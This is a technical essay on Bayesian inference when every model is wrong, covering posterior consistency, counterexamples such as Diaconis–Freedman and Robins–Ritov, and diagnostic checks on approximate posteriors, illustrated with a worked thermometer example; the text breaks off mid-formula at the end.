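His main assumption, which replaces the law of large numbers, is that the log-likelihood ratio per observation converges to −h(θ) for each θ. The past performance of each θ is then a guide to its future performance. Under some further conditions, the posterior density at θ shrinks roughly like e^(−t(h(θ)−h*)), where h* is the smallest value of h that the prior allows, so the posterior again concentrates where the divergence is smallest.

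The further conditions limit how much prior probability can go to hypotheses whose early performance is misleading, such as the hypothesis that the sequence observed so far will repeat forever. This hypothesis fits the past perfectly and usually fails soon afterwards, but at every stage a new hypothesis of the same kind fits all the data so far. If the prior gives these hypotheses too much weight, they can dominate the posterior indefinitely. Whether a prior meets the conditions depends on the unknown process that produces the data, so an analyst cannot check them by examining the prior alone.

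Shalizi also shows that, in the long run, the total variation distance between the posterior's prediction for the next observation and the best possible prediction is at most √h*. For the fair coin with hypotheses of 1/4 and 3/4, h* is 0.14, so the bound is 0.38. The actual distance is close to 0.25 once one hypothesis has nearly all the posterior probability.

His main example shows that predictions can be good even when every hypothesis is false and the posterior never settles down. A process repeatedly writes either a single 0 or a pair of 1s, each with probability one half, so every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains of every finite order k, in which the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols. All of them are wrong, because after a run of 1s the next symbol depends on whether the run's length so far is odd or even, and no fixed number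 of previous symbols is always enough to tell.

Chains with longer memories come closer to the process, so h* is zero, although no chain attains that value. The posterior moves towards ever longer memories without settling on any chain, and its predictions converge on the best possible ones. But the process can never produce the pattern 0, 1, 0, and every chain in the model gives that pattern a positive probability, so the posterior probability that it is possible stays at 100% however much data arrive.

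When every model is wrong, averaging several of them can also predict better than using the best one alone. Shalizi notes that for squared error, the error of the average prediction equals the average error of the models minus the variance of their predictions. If the true value is 10 and two equally weighted models predict 8 and 13, their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The variance of the two predictions is 6.25, so the average prediction of 10.5 has a squared error of 0.25. If the posterior put all its weight on the better model, the squared error would be 4.

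## Enlarging the model, and what its probabilities mean if it still omits the truth

The natural response to a wrong model is to enlarge it until it contains the truth. For example, instead of assuming normal noise, an analyst can put a prior on all possible noise distributions. This works if the prior puts enough probability near the true distribution, but with infinitely many parameters it is hard to tell whether it does.

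### How much prior probability the truth needs

Suppose independent observations come from a distribution p₀. As *Schwartz's Theorem and weak posterior consistency* (2021) defines it, the posterior is consistent at p₀ if the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of p₀ goes to 1. In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz proved that two conditions are enough for this. One is that the prior Π gives some probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth:

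$$\Pi\{p:\ \mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)<\delta\}>0\quad\text{for every }\delta>0$$

The other condition is that some statistical test can distinguish p₀ from every distribution outside the neighbourhood, with error probabilities that go to zero. If two distributions count as close whenever they give nearly the same averages for a few bounded, continuous functions, such tests always exist, so the KL condition is enough by itself.

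To see why, write the posterior probability of everything outside a neighbourhood U as

$$\frac{\int_{U^c}\prod_i \frac{p(y_i)}{p_0(y_i)}\,d\Pi(p)}{\int\prod_i \frac{p(y_i)}{p_0(y_i)}\,d\Pi(p)}$$

A distribution within δ of the truth loses at most δ of log-likelihood per observation on average. If such distributions have a total prior probability of m, the denominator is eventually at least about m·e^(−δn). The tests make the numerator fall like e^(−cn) for some positive c, so the ratio vanishes if δ is smaller than c. A small m delays this but does not prevent it. With m at one in a million, δ at 0.001 and c at 0.01, the bound on the ratio is still above 1 after 1,000 observations, and so uninformative, but it is 1.5% after 2,000 and two in a million after 3,000.

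Putting prior probability near the truth in total variation does not guarantee that the posterior will concentrate there. Suppose each observation is the number of attempts needed for a first success, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4. The prior gives 85% to the hypothesis that the success probability is 3/4. The rest goes to versions of the true distribution truncated at m, meaning that they allow no number above m, with prior probability e^(−2^m) for each m. The version truncated at m is at total variation distance (3/4)^m from the truth, so some versions are as close to it as we like. But a single observation above m rules that version out. After 1,000 observations the largest number is typically about 25, so the surviving versions have prior log-odds of about −34 million against 3/4, while the data favour them by only about 2,200. The gap widens with more data, because the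 prior probability of the surviving versions falls faster than the evidence for them grows.

David Freedman built a prior with similar behaviour in 1963. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) report that, in a topological sense, most combinations of a prior and a true distribution fail in this way when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. This result and a 1948 theorem of Joseph Doob both hold, though they seem to conflict. By Doob's theorem, the truths that make a posterior fail have a total prior probability of zero. This is reassuring to someone who believes the prior, but much less so to someone who chose it for convenience, since a set of truths with probability zero under one prior can have probability one under another.

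### A reasonable-looking prior that fails

Diaconis and Freedman described Freedman's first examples as built "with malice aforethought", and Bayesians could reply that nobody would use such priors. Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 example uses a prior that a practising Bayesian had suggested. The aim is to find θ from readings X = θ + error, where the errors have an unknown distribution that is symmetric around zero. The prior for θ is normal, and the prior for the error distribution is a symmetric version of the Dirichlet process, a standard choice for unknown distributions. A draw from the Dirichlet process is a distribution made of infinitely many spikes with random heights, whose locations come from a base distribution, in this case the Cauchy.

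Continuous readings are all different, so they give almost no information about where the spikes are. The calculation then reduces almost entirely to treating each error as an independent draw from the Cauchy distribution. As readings accumulate, the posterior settles where

$$H(\theta)=E\left[\log\left(1+(X-\theta)^2\right)\right]$$

is smallest. Suppose the correct θ is 0 and every error is either −a or +a. Then H is half the logarithm of 1 + 2a² + 2θ² + (a² − θ²)². If a is greater than 1, this is smallest at θ = ±√(a²−1), not at 0.

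Diaconis and Freedman smooth these two points into a density with three peaks, the highest at the centre. For instance, 10% of the errors might lie in a narrow peak at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 45% in each of two wider peaks at −3 and +3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The posterior then settles near either −2.6 or +2.6, each with a probability of about one half. After 1,000 readings, the log-odds against the correct value are about 160, although the ordinary average of the same readings is typically within about 0.1 of it.

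The enlarged model does no better than assuming Cauchy errors. It fails Schwartz's KL condition, because every draw from the prior is a set of spikes and the KL divergence of a smooth density from any set of spikes is infinite. In the published discussion of Diaconis and Freedman's paper, Andrew Barron called the Dirichlet process a poor prior here for the related reason that it makes the likelihood exponentially too small. A normal base distribution would avoid the failure, because the average squared distance is smallest at the centre. The Cauchy base also works if the true error density has a single peak of a suitably regular shape.

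Other small changes to a prior can matter as much. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, show that adding a single spike to a consistent prior can make it inconsistent. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, study predicting an outcome from a long list of yes-or-no variables. Under one family of normal priors, the estimates always converge to the right function, but they usually fail to if flat priors replace the normal ones.

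### Eighty survivors in a hundred

The same trouble can arise in an ordinary problem. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gives the example of estimating the average survival rate in a population of cancer patients. Of 100 patients drawn at random, 80 survive, so the rate is presumably about 80%. But survival depends on thousands of variables, such as the activity of each gene. An analyst who wants to leave nothing out therefore puts a prior on the function that gives the survival probability for every combination of their values.

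Suppose there are a million equally common types of patient, and the prior for each type's survival probability is uniform and independent of the others. The 100 patients almost certainly belong to 100 different types. Each survivor raises the estimate for one type from 1/2 to 2/3, each death lowers one to 1/3, and the other 999,900 types stay at 1/2. The posterior mean of the average survival rate is 0.50001. The analyst meant to assume very little, but the prior put the average rate at 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.0003, because the average of a million independent uniform variables is almost certain to be near 1/2.

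The post also gives a repair, which is to draw an overall average p from a uniform distribution and then draw each type's survival probability from a distribution with mean p. The posterior for the average then has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.04, as it would if the analyst had ignored the types.

However, the repair fails for subgroups. Suppose half the types carry a genetic marker, and 475 of 500 patients with the marker survive but only 325 of 500 without it. The repaired prior still makes the average survival rate of any large group of types almost equal to p, so the posterior gives both groups a survival rate of about 80%. The analyst can add a separate average for this marker, but there are far too many possible subgroups to do this for each one. Ritov (2025) makes the same objection to treating thousands of parameters as similar and unrelated in *From Thomas Bayes to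 Big Data*, and doubts that anyone is committed to what this implies about large groups.

Commenters on the post replied that someone who would be persuaded by the 80 survivors never believed the first prior, so the prior is at fault, not Bayes' theorem. This is correct, but it is little help to someone who has to write down a prior and cannot foresee everything it implies.

### When some outcomes are missing

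*Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (Robins and Wasserman 2012) simplifies an example that James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published in 1997. In the simplified version, researchers have 100,000 measurements x of each of 1,000 people. They record a person's outcome Y only with probability π(x), which they chose and therefore know. They want to estimate the average outcome in the population.

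Suppose half the types of patient are easy to reach, with a 90% chance that the hospital records the outcome, and half are hard to reach, with a 10% chance. Survival is 90% among the easy to reach and 30% among the hard to reach, so the correct average is 60%. Of 1,000 patients, the hospital would typically record 450 who are easy to reach, of whom 405 survived, and 50 who are hard to reach, of whom 15 survived. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate, a standard method in survey sampling, divides each recorded outcome by its chance of being recorded:

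$$\hat\psi=\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{recorded}}\frac{Y_i}{\pi(x_i)}=\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{405}{0.9}+\frac{15}{0.1}\right)=0.60$$

The likelihood contains π(x) only as a known factor that is the same for every survival function. This factor cancels, so the posterior does not depend on π unless the prior links survival to π.

| Method | Estimate of average survival | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
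| Independent uniform prior for each of a million types | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| One shared average for all types | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Separate averages for easy and hard to reach | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The repair that worked for the 100 patients now gives 0.84, more than 14 posterior standard deviations from the truth. Robins and Ritov proved that, at any sample size, no estimate that ignores π can be close to the truth for every survival function. Requiring survival to vary smoothly with x does not help either, because with 100,000 measurements survival would have to be almost constant.

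Separate averages solve the problem because they let survival depend on π. The economist Christopher Sims proposed a general version that divides the range of π into segments and estimates an average for each. Robins and Wasserman accept that such methods work but call them "frequentist pursuit". They argue that a subjective Bayesian who had already asked the designer of π for any views about survival would learn nothing more about it from π. On this view, the only reason to make survival depend on π is to imitate the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

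*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) gives a better reason for the link. The selection bias is the average survival among recorded patients minus the average in the whole population, which here is 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24. In general it equals the covariance of survival and π, divided by the average of π. Two independent random functions of many variables are almost uncorrelated, so an analyst who gives survival and π independent priors is nearly certain, before seeing any data, that there is no selection bias. With the million independent types, the prior standard deviation of the bias is 0.00023, and the actual bias is about 1,000 times larger. In one of Linero's models the prior variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of measurements, so an analyst who measures more about each patient becomes surer that the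 bias is zero. Few people would believe that, and letting survival depend on π removes this prior certainty.

*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) gets nearly the Horvitz–Thompson estimate by another Bayesian method. It computes an ordinary posterior, then uses the known π to work out what that posterior implies for the population. It also suggests that selection bias could arise in practice because older people answer their phones more often and may have different opinions from younger people.

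The Horvitz–Thompson estimate also has weaknesses. If π is never below 0.1, Robins and Wasserman's interval extends 0.43 either side of the estimate for 1,000 people, which is nearly useless, and 0.043 for 100,000. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, retell Debabrata Basu's story of a circus owner who wants the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. A statistician's plan picks Sambo, an average elephant, with probability 99/100, and the other 49 share the remaining 1/100 equally. If the plan picks Jumbo, the largest, the estimate of the total is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. In Datta and Polson's simulations with no selection bias, the posterior with one shared average had the smallest errors and Horvitz–Thompson had the largest.

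Different questions about the same data may need different priors. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues show that a prior whose estimates of a whole function converge as fast as possible can give very poor estimates of a single average of that function. Ritov concludes that such priors cannot represent one consistent set of beliefs, since a person would need to change them with each question.

### A mixture of every computable hypothesis

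The largest model anyone could hope to use contains every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of all these hypotheses in the 1960s. Each hypothesis is a program that reads the data so far and gives probabilities for the next symbol. A program ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add to at most 1.

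The log-loss guarantee for Bayesian averages implies that the total log-loss of this mixture, M, exceeds that of any program of length ℓ by at most ℓ·log 2. For a 1,000-bit program this bound is 693, however long the data. If that program is the truth, the KL errors of M's successive predictions add up to at most 693 on average. A total variation distance above 0.1 implies a KL error above 0.02, so the average number of steps at which M's predictions are more than 0.1 from the true probabilities is at most about 35,000, even in an endless sequence.

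The prior weights depend on the programming language. If a 1,000-bit program can translate one language into another, switching languages can reduce a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of up to 2^1000. That factor is fixed, so it does not prevent eventual convergence, but it can dominate predictions for any realistic amount of data.

No program can compute M, because some programs run forever without producing a prediction, and no general method can identify all of them. We can run more programs for longer and approach M from below, but we cannot know how close we are.

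No program can compute predictions with M's guarantee. Suppose one could, for sequences of 0s and 1s. We can then build a sequence by choosing, at every step, whichever symbol the program gives the lower probability, so the program loses at least log 2 per step. But this sequence is computable, so some program of finite length ℓ predicts it perfectly, and the guarantee limits the total loss to ℓ·log 2. After more than ℓ steps the loss exceeds that limit, which is a contradiction. The same construction works against every predictor that a computer can run, so any usable model omits some computable truth.

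People also cannot list all the hypotheses they can understand. The blogger nostalgebraist (2017) objects that Bayesian methods assume a complete set of hypotheses, with all the logical relations between them worked out. One suggested remedy is to treat a newly noticed logical relation as evidence. Suppose someone gives three statements a probability of 70% each, treats them as independent, then notices that the first implies the second and the second implies the third. Ruling out the impossible combinations raises the probability of the third statement to 95%, although the person has learned nothing about the world. Longer chains of implications make the probabilities more extreme.

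### What 95% can mean when every model is false

Someone who believes that every distribution in a model is false gives the model a probability of zero. If the posterior gives an interval a probability of 95%, that 95% cannot be the person's degree of belief that the interval contains the parameter value that produced the data. It is also not how often such intervals contain the true value. When the normal model assumed a variance of 1 but the readings had a variance of 4, its 95% intervals contained the true value 67% of the time.

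The philosopher Jan Sprenger, in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* (2020), treats the 95% as a degree of belief on the supposition that the model holds. People already understand likelihoods this way. They can work out that a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times running without believing that any real coin is exactly fair. The supposition needs no probability of its own, so a person can make it while sure that it is false. The 95% is right on the supposition that the variance is 1, but a person can't infer from it how confident to be about an instrument whose variance is 4. To act on the 95%, the person needs a separate reason to think that the model's errors make little difference to the decision.

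Stephen Walker's *Bayesian inference with misspecified models* (2013) instead interprets the probability as the probability that a parameter value is the KL-closest to the truth. Even a false model usually has a closest value, and the posterior usually settles on it, so the 95% refers to something real. But the model's likelihood is the probability of the data if θ is true, which can differ greatly from their probability if θ is merely closest.

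In the coin example with hypotheses of 1/4 and 3/4, the posterior odds for 3/4 were 729 to 1 after 53 heads in 100 flips. But 3/4 is the closer hypothesis whenever the real chance of heads is above 1/2, and after the same flips, someone who started with a uniform prior over that chance would give odds of only about 2.6 to 1 that it is above 1/2. The ordinary posterior therefore greatly overstates the probability that 3/4 is the closer hypothesis. Interpreting a hypothesis's posterior probability as the probability that it is the closest one requires a different likelihood or update rule.

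It also requires choosing what "closest" means. Olav Vassend, in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2019), compares an interpretation based on closeness to the truth with one based on suppositions. He argues that under both, the rational probabilities depend partly on what the person wants the hypotheses for. With the faulty instrument that sometimes reads 20, for example, the closest value depends on whether the person wants the average of all readings or the correct reading.

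Gelman and Shalizi treat models as testable assumptions. On their view, the 95% only shows what follows from those assumptions, and people should replace a model that fails its tests. This explains how people can discover that a whole model is wrong, which updating within the model cannot explain. After 1,000 readings with a variance of 4, the sample variance is about 67 standard deviations above what the normal model with variance 1 predicts, yet the posterior still gives that model's parameter values a total probability of 1. Anyone who compares the model's predictions with the data will reject the model at once. It is still unclear how far to trust the 95% from a model that has passed its tests, because a test may be too weak to detect the error that matters. Bruinsma and colleagues find this view reassuring because it lets analysts explore different assumptions, so they don't have to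 get the prior exactly right at the start.

A person can also report the range of answers from several models instead of choosing one. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post points out that this range can be narrow even when the priors differ widely. Suppose 100 readings average 0.2 and the prior for the true mean is flat. The probability that the mean is above zero is 98% if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and 84% if it has a standard deviation of 2. Reporting "84% to 98%" is more honest than reporting either number alone, but it does not settle what to do if the decision requires 90%.

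The usefulness of the range also depends on the set of models used to compute it. If the set includes every model within a small total variation distance, the range can cover almost everything between 0% and 100%, as the brittleness results show. The models in a narrow set may all share the same mistake. In this example, they all assume independent readings. With a noise standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of readings, the probability is 76%, which is below the reported range. A reader can at least notice the shared assumption if the report lists the models it covers.

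## Checking a posterior before relying on it

Comparing the answers from several models shows how much a conclusion depends on the assumptions that differ between them, but not which assumptions are wrong. Five checks can find many of the errors, but each misses some that another finds.

Suppose 100 thermometer readings have an average of 23.0 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The prior for the temperature is normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. The model wrongly assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2. The exact likelihood is slow to compute, so the analyst uses a fast approximation that equals its square, which in effect counts every reading twice. The working posterior has a standard deviation of 0.07 degrees. Removing the double counting would give 0.10, and correcting the noise level as well would give 0.20.

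| Check | What it compares | Double counting | Wrong noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The approximate and exact likelihoods, at draws from the posterior | Found and corrected | Missed |
| Power-scaling | The posterior before and after small changes to the prior or likelihood | Missed | Missed |
| Posterior predictive check | The real data and data simulated from the fitted model | Missed | Found, with a suitable summary |
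| Simulation-based calibration | Known parameter values and the posteriors computed from simulated data | Found | Missed |
| Held-out scoring | Predictions and new data | Missed | Found |

Reweighting, power-scaling and posterior predictive checks reuse draws from the working posterior, so they take little extra computing. Simulation-based calibration repeats the whole calculation on hundreds of simulated data sets, and held-out scoring needs data left out of the fit.

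### Reweighting the draws

Sampling from a posterior can take hundreds of thousands of likelihood evaluations. An exact likelihood that is too slow for that may still be fast enough to evaluate at a few thousand draws from the working posterior. Each draw θₛ then gets a weight, and weighted averages over the draws estimate averages under the exact posterior:

$$w_s=\frac{L(\theta_s)}{\tilde L(\theta_s)},\qquad E[h(\theta)]\approx\frac{\sum_s w_s\,h(\theta_s)}{\sum_s w_s}$$

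The evidence Z is usually unknown, but it would multiply every weight by the same factor, so it cancels. In the thermometer example, a draw at 23.0 degrees has a weight of 1, a draw at 23.1 has 1.6 and a draw at 23.2 has 7.4. Weighting the draws corrects the double counting and gives a standard deviation of 0.10.

If a few draws have most of the weight, the estimate is unreliable. When the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the effective share of the draws is about e^(−s²). That is 99% when s is 0.1, 37% when s is 1 and 2% when s is 2. For small errors, the total variation distance is at most about s/2, so the weights also show how wrong the working posterior was.

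The rule can overestimate the share of effective draws if the weights have a long tail. In the thermometer example, where s is 0.35, it gives 88%, but for 4,000 draws the share is typically about two-thirds. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes a better diagnostic, which fits a curve to the largest weights and estimates a number k that is higher when the tail is heavier. Reweighting works well if the estimate, written k̂, is below 0.5, and is still useful up to about 0.7. Above that, reweighting would need an impractical number of draws. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives a stricter limit for small samples, such as 0.67 for 1,000 draws.

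If both posteriors are normal with the same centre, k is one minus the ratio of the working variance to the exact variance. For the thermometer, k is 0.5, and it would reach 0.7 if the working posterior were 55% as wide as the exact one. A working posterior that is too wide is easier to correct, because no draw can then have a very large weight.

*Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) recommends checking k̂ even if the analyst does not plan to use the weights, because a high value suggests that the approximation is poor. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) applies the same limit to neural posterior estimation, accepting the reweighted draws only if k̂ is at most 0.7.

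Sometimes no exact likelihood is available for comparison. Timonen, Siccha and colleagues (2022), in *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference*, study models based on differential equations that a computer can solve only approximately. They draw samples using a rough solver, then reweight them using more and more accurate solutions until the results stop changing. If k̂ settles above 0.7, they make the rough solver more accurate and sample again. For a model of a drug binding to its receptor, sampling with the rough solver and reweighting to the software's default accuracy took about 100 seconds, compared with about 1,000 seconds for sampling at the default accuracy directly, and k̂ stayed below 0.5.

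An approximation with a high k̂ can still be useful. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* notes that k̂ tends to rise with the number of parameters. Suppose a model has 100 independent parameters, and the log error for each has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each parameter's own posterior is within about 0.1 of the ideal one in total variation. But the total log error has a standard deviation of 2, so only 2% of the draws are effective.

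Reweighting cannot detect a wrong noise level, because the exact likelihood also assumes a standard deviation of 1. It also cannot find a region the draws never reached. If the ideal posterior has two equal peaks and every draw lies in one of them, the weights may all be equal even though half of the probability is missing.

### Varying the prior and the likelihood

The most direct way to find out how much a posterior depends on an assumption is to change the assumption and refit the model, but this can be slow. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that avoids refitting. It raises either the prior or the likelihood to a power α close to 1 and reweights the existing draws by π(θ)^(α−1) or L(θ)^(α−1). A power above 1 strengthens the prior or likelihood, and a power below 1 weakens it. For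 independent observations, doubling the power of the likelihood is like observing each data point twice.

They measure how fast the posterior changes with each doubling of α, on a scale where 0.05 or more is a sign of sensitivity. For a normal posterior, 0.05 corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations. The pattern of changes suggests a cause:

- If the posterior is sensitive to the likelihood but not to the prior, the data dominate, as most default priors intend.
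- If it is sensitive to both, the prior and the data may conflict.
- If it is sensitive to the prior but much less to the likelihood, the data contain little information about that parameter.

In one of their examples, the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, and the likelihood is centred on 5 with standard deviation 1. The posterior mean is 4.3. Doubling the power of the prior lowers it to 3.8, and doubling the power of the likelihood raises it to 4.6. These opposite movements are typical of a conflict between the prior and the likelihood.

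Kallioinen and colleagues found a less obvious conflict when predicting body fat from thirteen measurements such as age, weight and wrist circumference. They gave every coefficient the same normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates looked reasonable, but the wrist coefficient had a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood. Wrists vary much less than abdomens (a variance of 0.83 compared with 102.65), so a wrist coefficient has to be larger to have the same effect on the prediction, but the prior was pulling it towards zero. After they scaled the priors to the data, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivity to the prior disappeared.

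They caution against adjusting priors just until the warnings stop. In this case nobody had intended the prior to be so informative, but if it had been based on real knowledge about wrists, changing it might have been wrong.

Power-scaling does not detect either mistake in the thermometer example. Doubling the power of the prior moves the posterior mean by only 0.0006 degrees, and doubling the power of the likelihood narrows the posterior from 0.07 to 0.05 degrees. These results look healthy because the check measures how much the likelihood affects the posterior, not whether the likelihood is right.

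Testing sensitivity by raising the prior to a power can also miss a bad prior. A uniform prior doesn't change when raised to a power, and a prior probability of zero stays zero. Someone who wrongly assumes that a coin's chance of heads is uniform between 0 and 0.6 would therefore find no sensitivity to the prior, even after 700 heads in 1,000 flips.

### Comparing simulated data with the real data

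A posterior predictive check draws a parameter value from the posterior, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. The analyst chooses a summary T, such as the average or the largest value, and compares its real value with the simulated ones. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, define the posterior predictive p-value as the probability that the simulated summary is at least as large as the real one:

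$$p=\Pr\bigl(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\bigr)$$

If p is close to 0 or 1, the fitted model rarely produces data like the real data in that respect.

When T is the average thermometer reading, the simulated averages centre on 23.0, p is about 0.5 and nothing looks wrong. When T is the standard deviation of the readings, the simulated values are close to 1.0 and vary by only about 0.07. The real value of 2.0 is 14 standard deviations away, so the check shows that the model's noise level is wrong. It still doesn't detect the double counting, because uncertainty about the temperature adds almost nothing to the variation between single readings.

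### Using the data twice

The average was very unlikely to fail this check, because the readings determine the centre of the posterior, so the real average is always close to the middle of the simulated averages. Critics therefore object that the check uses the data twice, once to fit the model and again to test it. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) says that this makes the checks conservative. Even when the model is true, the p-values tend to cluster around 0.5 instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1.

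Checking a model against the same data it was fitted to can make errors much harder to detect. Suppose the noise level and the calculation are right, and we fit the model to all 100 readings. To test whether the thermometer has drifted upwards, we compare the average of the last 50 readings with its simulated values. The p-value falls below 5% in only 0.2% of data sets without drift, and in 36% if drift has raised the last 50 readings by 0.5 degrees. If we instead fit the model to the first 50 readings and use it to predict the average of the last 50, the p-value falls below 5% in 5% of data sets without drift, as it should, and in 80% with the same drift.

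*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) recommends this kind of split, and *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) notes that it gives calibrated p-values under standard conditions. But it leaves less data for the fit, which can make some errors harder to detect.

Leave-one-out checks predict each observation from all the others, so each prediction uses nearly all the data. If the model is right, the observations should fall evenly across the percentiles of their predictions. In the thermometer example, about 33 of the 100 readings would fall outside their 95% prediction intervals instead of about 5. But each reading helps predict all the others, so the results are not independent. Tesso and Vehtari show that ordinary tests of evenness therefore reject models less often than they should, and propose tests that account for the dependence.

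Another reply is that evenly spread p-values are the wrong goal. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, cite Gelman's suggestion that such p-values are not necessarily desirable for evaluating a model's predictions. If the check is meant to show whether the fitted model can reproduce the average, then p = 0.5 is the right answer, because the model can. This is a good defence of using the check to find features that the model fails to reproduce. But it means that a p-value near 0.5 is weak evidence for the model, especially when fitting the model makes it match the summary being checked. Because conservative checks rarely raise false alarms, a p-value near zero is still strong evidence against the model.

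### Testing the computation on simulated data

Simulation-based calibration tests whether a program computes the posterior correctly. It draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a data set using that value, and runs the program on the simulated data. It then counts how many of the program's posterior draws lie below the value that generated the data. If the program is correct, its draws and that value have the same distribution given the data, so every possible count should be equally common over many repetitions.

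In the thermometer example, the double counting makes the posterior too narrow, so the true temperature ranks near the top or bottom too often. It falls outside the 95% interval in about 166 of 1,000 simulations instead of 50. The wrong noise level does not affect the ranks, because the simulated readings have the noise the model assumes. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the method cannot detect a difference between the model and the process that produced the real data. A failed check also does not show whether the mistake is in the simulator, the model's code or the sampling algorithm.

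The usual form of the check passes a program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. The true value also comes from the prior, so every rank is equally common. Modrák and colleagues show that this weakness, which many researchers thought was unavoidable, disappears if the check ranks a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters, such as the likelihood. In the thermometer example, the true temperature would have a higher likelihood than about 99% of draws from the prior, so its rank would nearly always be close to the top.

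The results are averages over the prior, so they can also hide a fault in a small region. If the approximation failed completely above 30 degrees but worked everywhere else, the share of 95% intervals that miss the truth would rise only from 5% to about 7%. A rise that small would be hard to notice in 200 simulations, but if the real temperature were 32, the interval would miss it.

### Recalibrating an approximate posterior

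Cai and colleagues use the same simulations to correct the width of a posterior. For each simulated data set, they compute how far the true value is from the approximate posterior's mean, in units of that posterior's standard deviation:

$$z=\frac{\theta_{\text{true}}-\text{posterior mean}}{\text{posterior standard deviation}}$$

If the posterior is right, z has a standard deviation of 1 across the simulations. If the standard deviation is larger, the method widens the real posterior by that factor. For the thermometer the factor is √2, so the posterior widens from 0.07 to 0.10. This is the same correction that reweighting gives, and it requires only the ability to simulate data.

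They tested the method by making a correct posterior three times too narrow. The method widened it by a factor of 3.08, and the adjusted 95% intervals contained the true value 95.1% of the time. They also applied it to the standard eight-schools example, using a fast approximation to estimate the average effect across schools. The method widened the approximate posterior by a factor of about 2.5. The correct posterior was only about twice as wide as the approximate one, but the approximate one was often off-centre too, so its adjusted intervals had to be wider than the correct posterior's to contain the true value often enough.

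Drawing the simulated true values from the posterior for the real data, instead of from the prior, concentrates them in the region that matters, but Cai and colleagues show that it can damage a posterior that was already exact. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a single reading, with noise of standard deviation 1, is 1. The exact posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. The simulated true values and readings then both centre on 0.5. Analysing these readings pulls the estimates halfway towards the prior mean again, to an average of 0.25. The method treats this pull as an error and reverses it, which moves the real posterior's mean to 0.75. It also reduces the standard deviation to 0.61, so the new posterior is centred in the wrong place and too narrow.

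They think recalibrating with posterior draws could still work for models with many similar groups, because the group estimates then resemble repeated draws from a well-known prior.

### Scoring predictions on held-out data

Someone who has held out some data can score the model's predictions of it. A common choice is the log score, the average log-density the model gave to the held-out observations. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) justifies this choice by its link with KL divergence. The table gives the expected score for a new thermometer reading.

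| Standard deviation of the posterior for the temperature | Assumed standard deviation of the noise | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (the working posterior) | 1 | −2.93 |
| 0.10 (double counting corrected) | 1 | −2.92 |
| 0.20 (both mistakes corrected) | 2 | −2.12 |
| 1.74 | 1 | −2.12 |

Correcting the noise level greatly improves the score, but correcting the double counting barely changes it. A score is also hard to interpret without a better model for comparison. An analyst who saw only −2.93 would not know that it was poor.

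The last row shows that a good score does not guarantee a good posterior. The posterior there has a standard deviation of 1.74 degrees, which is almost nine times too wide, but it gives the same predictions for a single reading as the correct analysis because the extra uncertainty about the temperature makes up for the noise missing from the model. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) gives other examples in which the approximation with the higher score is further from the exact posterior, and some in which the model with the higher score makes predictions with larger squared errors.

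Held-out data can also share an error with the original data. If the thermometer always reads half a degree too high, the new readings will be too high as well, and none of the five checks will detect the bias. Finding it requires comparing the thermometer with an outside standard, such as melting ice, whose temperature is known.

### Does the decision change?

An error in the posterior may not change the decision. Suppose a batch of medicine spoils above 23.3 degrees. Throwing it away costs 1 unit and using a spoiled batch costs 100, so throwing it away is better if the probability of spoilage is above 1%. The working posterior puts that probability at 0.001%. Correcting the double counting raises it to 0.13%, so the batch would still be used, but correcting the noise level raises it to 6.7%, so the batch would be thrown away.

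Watson and Holmes propose a way to look for such reversals without knowing what is wrong. They consider every distribution within a KL divergence C of the working posterior and find the one with the highest expected loss for a given action a. If L_a(θ) is now the loss from that action when the parameter is θ, the worst distribution is

$$\pi_{\text{worst}}(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta\mid y)\,e^{\lambda L_a(\theta)}$$

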